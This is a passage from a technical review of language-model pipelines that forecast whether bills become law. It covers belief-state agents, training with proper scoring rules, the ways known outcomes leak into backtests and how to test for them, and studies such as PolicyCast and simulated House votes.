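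At each step the model reads the history, then in one response updates the belief state, explains the change and chooses an action. It can search the web, have a cheaper model summarise selected pages, open a specific web address, query a data source or submit its forecast. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the history. The loop ends when the model submits its forecast, or after ten steps.

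The model writes down a new probability itself instead of calculating it with Bayes' rule, despite the pipeline's name. Murphy also built versions that applied the rule. In these, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and the software used the ratio of the two ratings to update the odds. The best of these versions did worse than the ordinary pipeline on 80 questions, with a Brier Index of 65.7 compared with 70.4, even though Murphy had tuned that version on the same questions.

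Murphy traces five runs on whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the estimate started at 50 percent and fell to 5 percent after the model found that renaming attempts usually fail. The estimate rose to 65 percent when the model found the president's executive order and saw that Google Maps had changed its label. After seven more steps without progress, the model concluded that the site used static map images, which take years to update, and submitted 28 percent. The other four runs did not reach this conclusion, and the five forecasts averaged 57 percent. The site did not adopt the name, so here the average was much worse than the best run.

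The main tests used 400 questions from ForecastBench, half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and half about data series such as share prices:

| Change to the pipeline | Questions | Effect on Brier Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the belief state, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 400 | +3.0 (2.0 to 4.3) |
| Adding the belief state, Gemini 3 Flash | 399 | +2.0 (1.1 to 3.0) |
| Adding the belief state, GPT-5.4 | 400 | −0.4 (−0.9 to 0.0) |
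| Discarding all but the latest step and belief state | 92 | +2.4 (−0.2 to 4.4) |

With both Gemini models, nearly all of the gain came from the market and platform questions. Accuracy rose with the number of runs averaged, and averaging log-odds worked slightly better than plain averaging. Murphy tried pulling the forecast towards 50 percent when runs disagreed, but tuning set the pull to zero. Platt scaling with a separate offset for each source of questions did not clearly improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts. A supervisor like Alur and colleagues' did worse than the plain average in preliminary tests.

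The belief state's benefit may not carry over to bills. In Murphy's tests, the model saw the current market price or crowd forecast for each market and platform question. With the belief state, the typical spread between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs on these questions fell from 9 percentage points to 3. One possible reason is that the belief state keeps the model close to the price, which most bills do not have, but Murphy does not test this.

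*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar notebook that models carried from one forecast date to the next on the same question. The notebook cut research costs by a median of 24 percent but improved the Brier scores of only six of the 12 models.

The submission step in Murphy's software does not accept probabilities below 2 percent, but only 1.7 percent of bills in the 118th Congress became law. Before any recalibration, the pipeline would therefore overestimate the average new bill's chance of becoming law, even if the model's own estimate were correct. The pipeline is cheap enough to use on many bills, since five runs on each of the 400 questions cost about $250, or roughly 60 cents a question.

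### Training on outcomes

Developers can also train the model itself to forecast better. They give it resolved questions with only the information available on the forecast date, have it answer each one several times, and reward each answer according to a proper scoring rule. Training then makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

Turtel and colleagues rewarded each answer by how far its score exceeded the average of eight answers to the same question. The same method can be applied to the five forecasts for the Model Audit Act, using the Brier score. If the bill fails, the 3 percent answer scores 0.003 better than average and the 10 percent answer scores 0.006 worse. If the bill becomes law, the 10 percent answer scores 0.082 better than average, which is enough to outweigh its below-average scores on many failed bills.

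Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, but the rules penalize particular errors differently. In August 2026 Turtel and colleagues compared five of these rules by training the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with them. They used 7,076 questions drawn from news events for training and 965 for testing. The answer was yes for 27.0 percent of the training questions and 28.5 percent of the test questions.

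| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Always forecasting 28.5 percent would score 0.204. The untrained model beat that score by 9 percent, and the best trained model beat it by 19 percent. Training mattered much more than the choice of scoring rule for the reward. The Brier reward produced the best ranking of events and the logarithmic reward the best calibration, but the differences were small. Turtel and colleagues trained most versions only once. When they repeated the Brier and logarithmic training three times, small differences in overall performance changed from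 one repetition to the next.

The Beta(2,8) rule looks attractive for bills because it gives more weight to errors at low probabilities. The test cannot show whether it would help, since more than a quarter of the events in it happened. Adding past bills to the training questions should also lower the rate of yes answers the model learns, though no published test has measured by how much.

*AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents that forecast the same question on several dates. Their reward combines a forecasting score with a penalty for malformed answers. Properly formatted answers receive no penalty, so the penalty does not change which forecasts earn the highest reward.

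### What matters most for legislation

No published study appears to have removed the steps of a pipeline one at a time on questions about legislation. What follows is therefore inferred from how legislatures work and from results on other questions.

Reading official records probably matters most. A legislature's site gives a bill's current text, its stage and the date of each action, which a headline can leave unclear. A pipeline could query these records directly, as Murphy's pipeline does for economic data and chess rankings.

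A pipeline could also use a statistical model of bill passage. For questions about French temperatures, Murphy's pipeline skips the language model and counts how often temperatures exceeded the threshold in past years. That method scored 59.1 on the Brier Index, while a competing agent that used a language model scored 51.0. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which removing the language model from several systems that forecast numerical series left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

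There is some direct evidence that tracking a measure through its stages improves forecasts. Le and colleagues gave language models the text of 99 bills and got a balanced accuracy of 0.80. Adding dated earlier events from each bill's history raised it to 0.89, and all of the gain came from the 36 percent of bills that had such events on record. Ye and colleagues found a similar effect on prediction-market questions, where only models with research tools forecast better as events unfolded. A pipeline should therefore run again whenever a bill's record changes.

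The pipeline uses procedure to work out which steps remain and how long they take. If the House approves the Model Audit Act on 20 July, that helps the bill but leaves the Senate less than two weeks to act. Procedure also limits which forecasts are consistent with each other. For example, a bill cannot be more likely to pass both chambers than to pass the House. Pipelines often break such rules when they answer each question separately. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to reconcile related forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them. It reduced contradictions by 82 to 90 percent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent, compared with 2.7 percent without the reasoning. The limits that procedure sets also depend on the question's resolution criteria. If the question also resolves yes when the audit requirement becomes law as part of another bill, a yes does not require the House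 to approve the Model Audit Act.

Pipelines should also treat official statements of intent with caution. A sponsor who promises a vote by spring may be trying to build support, and a leader who announces a deal may not have the votes. In the WorldAtlas example, a real executive order led most runs to expect a change that the site never made. A pipeline can guard against this by recording who made each statement, when, and whether that person controls the next step. A House committee chair can schedule a promised markup, but the same chair's promise that the Senate will act should hardly change the forecast.

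## How known outcomes leak into a test

In a backtest, a forecaster answers questions whose outcomes are already known, using only what was public on a past forecast date. Leakage is any later information about an outcome that reaches the forecaster. Even a little leakage can distort a test on legislation, because so few bills succeed. Suppose that 25 of 1,000 bills become law, and that a model's only information about them is that five particular bills became law. If it gives those five a probability of 100 percent and every other bill 2.5 percent, its Brier score is 0.0196, compared with 0.0244 for a forecaster who gives all 1,000 bills 2.5 percent. That 20 percent improvement is larger than the 17 percent that Nay's combined model achieved on newly introduced bills.

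### Routes of leakage

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many published scores for these forecasters are hard to trust because outcomes reach the models in ways that researchers overlook. The most obvious way is through the training data. Training data that run into 2026 probably include the news that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, so asking a model trained on them to forecast the bill's outcome as of 28 November 2025 tests its recall.

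Testing only on events after a model's stated training cutoff does not fully prevent leaks. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, and do not guarantee that the training data contains no later text. Data that developers add in the last stages of training can be newer than the rest. Paleka and colleagues tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had an official cutoff of October 2023 and answered that it had no knowledge of later events. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date and occasion of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. That answer may have been a guess, since a visit was already under discussion in October.

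Search can also bring in later information. Developers often limit search results by date in backtests, as *TimeSeek* (2026) does when testing ten models on 150 prediction markets. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how well such limits work in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They searched Google for pages dated before each of 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus had opened, and had a language model rate the roughly 39,000 results. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41 percent, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81 and 55 percent. These are estimates, since the model's ratings matched those of human readers on only 76 percent of 134 sample pages, although most of the disagreements were small.

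A date filter can let through information from after the cutoff. A law firm may publish an analysis of a bill in June and add a line in December saying that the governor has signed it, while the search engine still dates the page to June. A legislature's own page for a bill keeps the same address for years and always shows the latest action. An old article can have a sidebar of new headlines, and some sites report the wrong date for their last update. Omissions can also reveal outcomes: if a page lists every AI law that a state enacted up to 2026, any bill missing from the list failed. Later information also got into Le and colleagues' policy data, where 229 of the "prior events" they kept cite analyses published after the bill's date.

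El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaks on 93 questions from 2025 for which the search had returned a page with the answer. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without any documents, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. Because the researchers picked questions with a known leak, the average effect on a whole test would be smaller. Leaks are more common for older questions, since their pages have had longer to change. About 46 percent of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27 percent for 2025. This is a problem for tests on legislation, which often have to go back several years to find enough bills that became law.

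Even an unchanged page can leak information through its place in the search results, because search engines rank old pages using today's knowledge. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Similarly, the bill that became the Affordable Care Act began as a housing measure. A search for its number, limited to the weeks before the health text replaced the original, might still return articles on health reform. The articles would all predate the change, but their ranking would reveal what the bill was about to become.

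The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects resolved questions, and one asks whether Congress will enact a federal privacy law before 2030. That question can have resolved already only if Congress has enacted such a law, so a model that knows the test date can answer yes without any other evidence. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset, and at least 10 percent of those in another, had resolved early in this way. They recommend keeping only questions whose answer could have been confirmed as either yes or no by the time the researcher collects them.

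Questions written from news reports can also reveal their answers, because reporters cover what happened far more often than what did not. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple classifiers could answer more than 80 percent of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly from such patterns. A legislative equivalent would be "Will Governor Hochul sign the RAISE Act after legislators agree to model it on California's law?" The wording reveals that Hochul and the legislators reached a deal.

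Known outcomes can also leak in when a researcher selects questions by whether the evidence pointed the right way. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays prediction markets using a frozen copy of the discussion site Reddit, which keeps out later pages. But Wang, Wang and Deng point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) that *Hindcast* keeps only markets for which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. A similar test on bills would leave out every bill that commentators had wrongly expected to pass.

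The forecast date can also reveal the outcome. If a test sets each forecast one week before the bill's fate was settled, the dates for enacted bills will be spread across the session, while most failed bills will share a date just before the session ended. A model could then tell many of the enacted bills from the failed ones by the date alone.

Legislators also introduce the same bill more than once, often in both chambers at once. If a random split puts the House version in the training data and an identical Senate version in the test data, the model can learn from the first that leaders ignored the proposal that session. Reintroduction in a later Congress is a less serious problem, because a real forecaster in 2025 would know that the 2023 version had died, but the score will still overstate how well the model handles new proposals. In Le and colleagues' data, six titles appear in both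 the training and test data. Comparing the bills' texts as well as their numbers would catch most of these repeats.

Paleka and colleagues also argue that a good score may not carry over to real forecasting even if nothing leaks. Models can copy human forecasts they find online, and a test can reward a lucky bet. For example, a forecaster answering many questions in 2023 about US politics in 2025 could have assumed that one candidate would win the presidency and answered everything accordingly. This strategy would do very well half the time and very badly the other half, so it would be more likely to top a ranking than honest probabilities would. The same could happen in a test on bills from a single Congress, since the outcomes of many bills depend on which party controls it.

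### When a test is valid

In *Large Language Models*, the economists Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan set out a condition for valid prediction with these models, which they call "no training leakage". Let $D_r$ be 1 if a researcher includes bill $r$ in a test, let $t_r$ record whether the bill was in the model's training data, and let $\ell_r$ be the model's error on it. The average error in the test is a fair estimate if

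$$E\left[\sum_r D_r\left(\frac{P(t_r \mid D_r = 1)}{P(t_r)} - 1\right)\ell_r\right] = 0 .$$

The fraction measures how much a bill's inclusion in the test changes the probability that the developer trained on it. If inclusion doesn't change that probability, the fraction is 1 and the whole term is zero. If inclusion raises it, and the model does better on bills it was trained on, the test overstates the model's accuracy.

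Suppose a model's average squared error is 0.02 on bills in its training data and 0.18 on other bills. If 80 percent of the bills in a test were in its training data, its average error on the test will be 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.18, or 0.052. On next year's bills, none of which it was trained on, its average error will be 0.18.

Whether a test is fair depends on what the researcher wants to know. A random sample of past bills fairly tests how well a model predicts the collection it was drawn from, but it gives little evidence of how well the model predicts future bills. For future outcomes, Ludwig and his co-authors recommend an open-weight model, whose published weights cannot change, and a test that uses only documents from after the weights came out. They consider closed models such as GPT and Claude unsuitable because the developers do not disclose the training data and may keep adjusting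 the models. Paleka and colleagues are less strict and treat a model's release date as the latest date of any information it could contain, provided the developer does not later add new facts to its system prompt.

In a forecasting test, the outcomes must come after the model's release date. The test can still include bills that appear in the model's training data, because a pipeline in live use often has training data on pending bills too.

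### Tests for leakage

The most direct test for leakage is to ask a model for something it could know only from training. Ludwig and his co-authors gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills introduced in Congress between 1973 and 2016. It completed 344 of the descriptions word for word, which is strong evidence that it had seen at least some of them in training. But an exact match does not prove that the model knows the bill's outcome, and a model can know the outcome without being able to recite the description.

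They also asked GPT-4o to predict from each description whether the bill would pass each chamber. It was right 91.2 percent of the time for the House and 92.5 percent for the Senate, which they attribute to leakage. But only 7.4 percent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 percent passed the Senate, so always answering no would have been right more often. The completed descriptions are therefore much better evidence of leakage than the predictions.

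Another direct test is to run a pipeline without search. Wang and colleagues did this for the 287 questions in their backtest, FABENCH. The best model had a Brier Index of 55.0, compared with 50 for always forecasting 50 percent, and they concluded that none of the models seemed to know the outcomes. Since 62 percent of the answers were yes, a constant forecast of 62 percent would have scored about 51.5, which reduces the best model's advantage to about 3.5 points. This test can rule out widespread recall, but it cannot show whether a small advantage comes from judgement or from a few remembered answers, which would be enough to distort the score on bills.

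In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) test for leakage without needing to know the outcomes. In one example, they gave a model US interest rate, growth and inflation figures for early 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for the interest rate a year ahead. They then repeated the request, changing only the stated date, to February 2030. If the model used only the permitted information, its range of forecasts should be the same both times. Different ranges suggest that information about 2006 from its training is affecting the forecasts.

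A second version of the test sets the limit on the model's knowledge at the real forecast date. This version also detects when a model uses its knowledge of the period's background, such as policy debates, which it will lack when it forecasts the real future. Eliseev and Seleznev ran both versions on three open-weight models for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each real and each fake date. None of the models passed either version.

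A fake-date test cannot prove whether a model's forecasts rely on leaked information. A model may fail because it reacts to the date for some other reason, or pass because the same later knowledge affects both sets of forecasts. The test would be harder to use on bills, because the same bill can have a very different chance in 2005 and in 2030 if a different party controls Congress. The prompt would have to state who holds the majority and how much of the session is left. Names and dates in the text would also have to change, or the model could recognise the bill.

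A third approach is to compare scores on questions that resolved before and after the training cutoff. If a model does much better on the earlier ones, it may be remembering answers, but the later questions may also be harder. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, separated these explanations by comparing two models with different cutoffs. On questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, trained on data from most or all of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so its lead on the 2024 questions probably came from memory.

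Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff can show that a test as a whole is contaminated, but it cannot identify which answers leaked. It also relies on stated cutoffs, and Li and colleagues give DeepSeek's as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. Applying the comparison to bills would require matching periods at the same stage of the session. Because more bills become law near the end of a Congress, a model with a cutoff in mid-2024 would be tested on far more successful bills after the cutoff than before. Its Brier score would probably get worse even if nothing had leaked.

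Many researchers have tried the easier solution of telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li and colleagues tested this on nine models by telling each one to use only information from before January 2023. They then compared its scores on about 200 questions that resolved before any model's cutoff with its scores on about 275 that resolved after every model's cutoff. The instruction removed only 48 percent of the gap in scores between the two groups. It removed 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, the category closest to legislation, perhaps because heavy news coverage makes political outcomes harder for models to suppress.

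Asking models to reason in writing before answering did not solve the problem. Reasoning models, which developers train to work this way, had a larger remaining gap than ordinary models (0.086 against 0.064), even though 98.8 percent of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. Reading a model's explanation is therefore a poor way to check for leakage. Ludwig and his co-authors also found little improvement when they told GPT-4o to ignore anything after a bill's introduction. It still completed 330 of the bill descriptions exactly, compared with 344 without that instruction.

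### Three ways to control what a forecaster can search

Prompts cannot make a model forget, so the test has to use outcomes from after its training. Researchers then have to stop search from returning later information, and three backtests from 2026 do so in different ways:

| | Bench to the Future 2 | Agentic Time Machine | FABENCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,417, asked in October 2025 | 61 from an earlier benchmark and 80 from Polymarket | 287, dated 1 July 2026 |
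| What the forecaster can search | a frozen collection of web pages | the live web, filtered | a news archive and the live web, filtered |
| What the filter is given | no filter | the page, forecast date, question and answer | the page and forecast date |
| Pages with unclear dates | – | allowed | withheld |

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, describe Bench to the Future 2, a forecasting benchmark built by the company FutureSearch. More than a third of its questions concern regulation or government policy. FutureSearch downloaded about 10,100 pages for each question when the question was created, so the collection should not contain the outcome. The team dropped 82 of its original 1,499 questions, including some with ambiguous criteria and some whose outcomes could be known before the question was asked.

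The main weakness is that forecasters can find only what FutureSearch downloaded. On 89 of 200 hard questions, a strong model was on the wrong side of 50 percent in all eight runs. Liptay and colleagues could not tell whether the decisive page was missing, the question was too hard, or the outcome was unlikely. For a bill, the decisive page could be a committee notice that FutureSearch did not save. Wang and colleagues point out that the search tool ranks pages with a live Google search before discarding those outside the collection, so later events can still affect the order. The questions have also started to become unsuitable for newer models, which may already know the outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025.

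*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets forecasters search the live web. A language model checks every search result and page, and removes anything that postdates the forecast date or gives away the answer. The checking model receives the question and the correct outcome so that it can recognise the answer. With the filter on, the scores of five models on 61 questions fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100, which shows how much they had relied on looking up answers.

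Chai and colleagues checked a sample of the filter's decisions against labels assigned without knowing those decisions. The filter missed 2 of 26 leaks among search results and none of 41 among full pages, but about one in four of the pages it blocked were safe. One missed search result gave the answer to the question, the top film at the box office. The filter also lets through pages with no clear date, and in another case an undated social media post misled the forecaster with a share index value from a different day.

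Giving the filter the answer can also make it block predictions that turned out to be correct. It blocked a list of predicted Oscar nominees, published before the announcement, because the list correctly included the film in the question. Suppose two newspapers disagree about whether a governor will sign a bill. The filter is more likely to block whichever prediction turns out to be right. The remaining evidence would then lean towards the wrong answer, and the pipeline would score worse than it would in real use. The forecaster also receives an "access restricted" message for each blocked page, which might be a clue if the page's address suggests what it reports.

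FABENCH avoids this by keeping the question and the answer from the model that reviews pages. The reviewer removes sidebars and advertisements, then decides only whether the remaining content was public before the forecast date. If it was not, or if the timing is unclear, the reviewer withholds the whole page. It withheld 16.0 percent of 302,561 pages. A forecaster gets the same error message whether a page was withheld or is unavailable. Half of the search results come from an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before the forecast date and from old versions of Wikipedia articles, none of which can contain later events.

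To check the reviewer, Wang and colleagues had the same model assess 3,087 pages again with more reasoning. The two reviews agreed on 95.7 percent of pages, and the second found later information in only 14 pages that had passed the first. This check would not catch mistakes that the model makes consistently. Comparing results with those from the archive alone is a better safeguard. Adding the screened web to the archive, or replacing the archive with it, raised no model's Brier Index by more than 1.5 points, so any leaks from the web had little effect on average scores. However, the archive lacks many pages from regulators and agencies, which matters for legislation.

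FABENCH's remaining weakness is probably its questions. Some of the question writers searched the open web while drafting, so they could see outcomes. The set also includes only questions settled by mid-September 2026, although some deadlines are as late as the end of December. A question with a December deadline can usually be settled by September only if the event has already happened, which is the early-resolution problem that Paleka and colleagues describe. Dropping every question with a deadline after mid-September would fix the early-resolution problem.

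### Waiting for the outcome

A prospective test, in which researchers record forecasts before the outcomes exist, prevents all of these leaks, but it is slow. If researchers recorded forecasts for 1,000 randomly chosen bills at the start of a Congress, about 17 would become law at the 118th Congress's rate, and the last result would arrive two years later. The model would be out of date by then, and 17 enacted bills would be too few to distinguish between two good pipelines. A test on EU proposals could take even longer.

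Researchers can get results sooner by asking about steps before enactment, such as whether a committee will hold a markup by June or whether a chamber will vote before the summer recess. These questions resolve within months, and they resolve yes more often than questions about enactment do. But a pipeline that predicts markups well may still predict the other chamber's actions poorly, so these tests cannot replace tests of enactment.

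Another option is to save the evidence now and test pipelines on it later. A researcher could download the news and official records on several hundred pending bills on a fixed date each month, as FutureSearch did for its questions. Once the outcomes were known, anyone could test a new pipeline on the saved pages, provided its model's training ended before the outcomes. The researcher would wait two years only once, instead of for every new version of a pipeline, and could reuse the collection until newer models had been trained on the results.

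Short prospective tests can also check a backtest. Chai and colleagues compared scores from their filtered backtest with live scores from one week in May 2026 and found a correlation of 0.92. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the 11 data points came from five methods, three of which contributed three runs each. A high correlation also shows only that the backtest ranks methods in much the same order, and every score could still be too high. For bills, the comparison should therefore cover the size of the scores as well as their order, and use the same kind of questions with a similar share of successes. If a pipeline is much more accurate on past markups than on upcoming ones, its backtest on enactment probably leaks too.

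## Language model forecasts of bills and votes

Researchers have tested language models on whether bills become law and on how individual legislators vote. In the studies below, the researchers gave the models the documents, so none tests a full pipeline that searches for its own evidence. Votes provide far more data than enactments. One simulation covers 27,770 votes, while the most direct test of enactment covers 99 bills.

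### Enactment in PolicyCast

That test is part of PolicyCast, a dataset that Le and colleagues published in September 2026. It contains 1,260 AI policies, including bills, agency rules, executive orders and national strategies, and 711 published analyses by law firms, think tanks, news outlets and others.

The enactment test covered 99 bills, of which 38 became law and 61 failed. A model received each bill's summary and provisions and estimated the probability that it would become law. The prompt also included the enactment rate for AI bills in Congress, which was 14 of 558, or 2.5 percent. In one version, the model also received up to eight dated events from before the decision. In another, eight simulated participants discussed the bill for three rounds, and a final model call combined their views.

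| Forecaster | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same answer for every bill | 0.50 |
| Rule based only on whether the bill is a US federal one | 0.86 |
| Language model with the bill's text | 0.80 |
| Language model with the text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Eight simulated participants and a final synthesis | 0.96 |

The language model read the bills but did worse than a rule that predicts failure for every federal bill and success for every other bill. The set has 38 successes and 61 failures, so the rule can reach its score of 0.86 only if more than two thirds of the non-federal bills became law. In American state legislatures the usual share is perhaps 15 to 30 percent, so the rule's high score comes largely from the choice of bills. On a company's list of pending state bills, the rule would give every bill the same answer and score 0.5. The language model's score might also fall on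 such a list if the model relied partly on recognising which government a bill came from. Scoring federal and non-federal bills separately would show whether it did.

The model with earlier events did better than the rule, but by a margin that could be chance. If $r_1$ is the share of enacted bills that a forecaster classifies correctly and $r_0$ the share of failed bills, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is about

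$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{38}+\frac{r_0(1-r_0)}{61}} .$$

With both shares at 0.89, this is 0.03, the same as the model's lead over the rule. The lead amounts to about two more enacted bills classified correctly, or four more failed ones. Comparing the two forecasters bill by bill would be more precise, since both answered the same questions.

The events themselves are a bigger concern. Le and colleagues took them from the published analyses, and the whole improvement came from the roughly 36 bills with any events on record. The researchers checked 320 events proposed for 50 policies and found that quotations in the sources supported 289. But many of the events they kept are sourced to analyses published after the bill's date. An analyst who already knows that a bill became law will tend to mention the events that led to it, so even an accurate list of earlier events can reveal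 the outcome.

Whether a bill has any recorded events could also be a clue to its outcome, because analysts probably write more about bills that become law than about bills that die in committee. Le and colleagues removed phrases such as "signed into law" and "vetoed" from the model's input, but this would not remove that clue. A simple test would be to tell a model only whether a bill has any recorded events and measure how well it predicts the outcome.

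The events can also come from very late in a bill's life. If the last one is the second chamber's approval, the model only has to predict what the governor or president will do. Such events, like the newest bill versions in Nay's test, make forecasting much easier than it is on the day a bill is introduced.

The score of 0.96 is not a forecasting result, because the models had training data from after 64 percent of the bills and may have known many of the outcomes. If they remembered all of those outcomes and scored 0.89 on the remaining bills, the overall score would be 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.89, or 0.96, assuming both groups had similar shares of successes. Memory could therefore explain the gain without any benefit from the discussion.

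Le and colleagues acknowledge that they have incomplete records of which models some versions used and how they selected the bills from 173 proposals. Of the 1,233 policies they audited in their wider collection, they recorded 428 as in force, 792 as pending and only 13 as dead, so many of the 61 failed bills in the test must come from outside that collection or have a different status there.

The three models that made most of PolicyCast's predictions are also several generations behind the best models of late 2026. They are a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Newer models might judge a bill's prospects better, but their training data would also include more of the outcomes. Even GPT-3.5, with a stated cutoff of September 2021, used a term specific to the outcome in four of its six answers about events from 2023 onwards, and in five when the researchers repeated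 the test.

Although the models gave probabilities, Le and colleagues scored them only by balanced accuracy, which ignores how confident each forecast was.

### Who is affected, and what simulated debate adds

PolicyCast also tests whether it helps to have a language model play each interested party separately. For 153 policies from 2024 or later, a model judged which of 34 groups, such as chipmakers, a policy would materially affect, and whether it would help or harm them. In one setting, a single prompt covered all the groups. In the other, the model answered separately as each group. The scores below are F1 scores, with the benefit-or-harm score averaged over the two answers:

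| | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the group affected? One prompt | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Is the group affected? Separate agents | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Benefit or harm? One prompt | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Benefit or harm? Separate agents | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The single prompt scored highest in every comparison. On the first question, the separate agents did worse than a simple measure of text similarity, which scored 0.30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the reference answers from the expert analyses, so these scores measure agreement with the model's interpretation of those analyses, not with what happened to the groups.

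Letting the agents communicate did not help either. When each agent read the others' answers and revised its own once, the scores changed by at most 0.02. In a longer test on 20 policies, Qwen2.5-72B agents exchanged messages for 20 rounds. Messages to chosen recipients lowered the benefit-or-harm score by 0.09, and showing every agent all the answers lowered it by 0.04. Formal debate left the score unchanged, mainly because the agents revised only 4 percent of their answers.

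A further experiment suggests why simulated bargaining is a poor guide to real bargaining. Le and colleagues took 121 cases in which an agent had accepted a partner's proposal and reran each decision with different prompts. Agents took the proposed action 5.8 percent of the time when the prompt contained no proposal, 35.5 percent when it included the partner's full argument, and 40.5 percent when it only named the action as an option. The partner's argument had no measurable effect beyond that of mentioning the option. A simulated senator who agrees to a compromise may likewise be responding to its mention in the prompt, so the agreement is weak evidence that the real senator would agree.

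Fine-tuning helped more than simulated debate. Le and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on earlier policies and tested it on 644 later records, with the affected groups merged into 12 categories. It scored 0.62 on identifying which groups a policy affects and 0.85 on whether the policy benefits or harms them. The best scores from the much larger prompted models were 0.43 and 0.67. Some of this advantage may come from learning how the researchers and their software assign labels, since the training and test labels came from similar sources. On 260 pairings of a policy with a named organisation, the gain was smaller, from 0.61 without fine-tuning to an average of 0.69 over five training runs. The researchers did not fine-tune a model to predict enactment, for which they had only 99 resolved bills.

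Giving the models 16 labelled examples from earlier policies improved the benefit-or-harm score in eight of nine settings. Adding earlier events usually lowered that score in a small test on 17 policies, although the events had raised the enactment score. A pipeline that forecasts both enactment and benefit or harm may therefore need different evidence for each.

### Votes in the US House

Recorded votes allow a much larger test of language models. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) simulated 432 members of the House of Representatives in the 117th and 118th Congresses (2021 to 2025). The language model receives each member's party, committees, education, district details, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. It then considers a bill as a trustee, who uses their own judgement, as a delegate, who does what constituents want, and as a follower of the party's leaders. The model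 combines these views into a vote for, a vote against or an abstention.

The simulation predicts the votes of influential members first. These are the Speaker, the two party leaders, the chair of the committee that introduced the bill, and members of groups with an interest in it. The other agents see those predicted votes before choosing their own.

Li, Gong and Jiang put the votes in date order, tested on the latest ones, and compared the agents with five models trained on past votes. The table gives the accuracy of the best trained model in each test and of the agents running on GPT-4o mini:

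| Votes available for training | Best trained model | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest 20% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| Earliest 40% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Earliest 60% | 91.7% | 92.1% |

The agents' advantage nearly disappeared as the trained models got more data. The agents' main benefit is that they need only a few votes per member, which would help with newly elected legislators.

Li, Gong and Jiang do not report the most important baseline, the accuracy of predicting that every member votes with their party's leaders. If members do so on 92 percent of votes, the agents, at 91.8 percent accuracy, do no better than this baseline. Removing the step in which leaders vote first cut the agents' accuracy to 80.7 percent, so they depend heavily on cues from leaders. Removing members' personal details, which include party, cut it to 82.9 percent, while removing details of the district cut it only to 90.9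 percent.

Li, Gong and Jiang also tested whether the model was remembering how each member had voted. Replacing names and bill numbers with random numbers lowered accuracy to 90.8 percent, and swapping the names of members with different views lowered it to 90.1 percent. These small drops suggest the agents rely on the profiles. But the bill's content stayed in the prompt, so the model could still have recognised a famous bill and remembered how the parties split on it. The profiles also draw on Wikipedia pages as of March 2024, after many of the votes. The paper gives no training cutoffs, but GPT-4o mini came out in 2024, so its training data probably cover much of the test period.

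Even at 92 percent accuracy, the predictions would be wrong for about 35 of the 432 members on a typical vote. If most of those errors were in the same direction, the predicted margin could be off by nearly 70 votes, far more than the majority party's lead in seats in the 118th Congress. The test covers only bills that reached a recorded vote.

### Votes in the European Parliament

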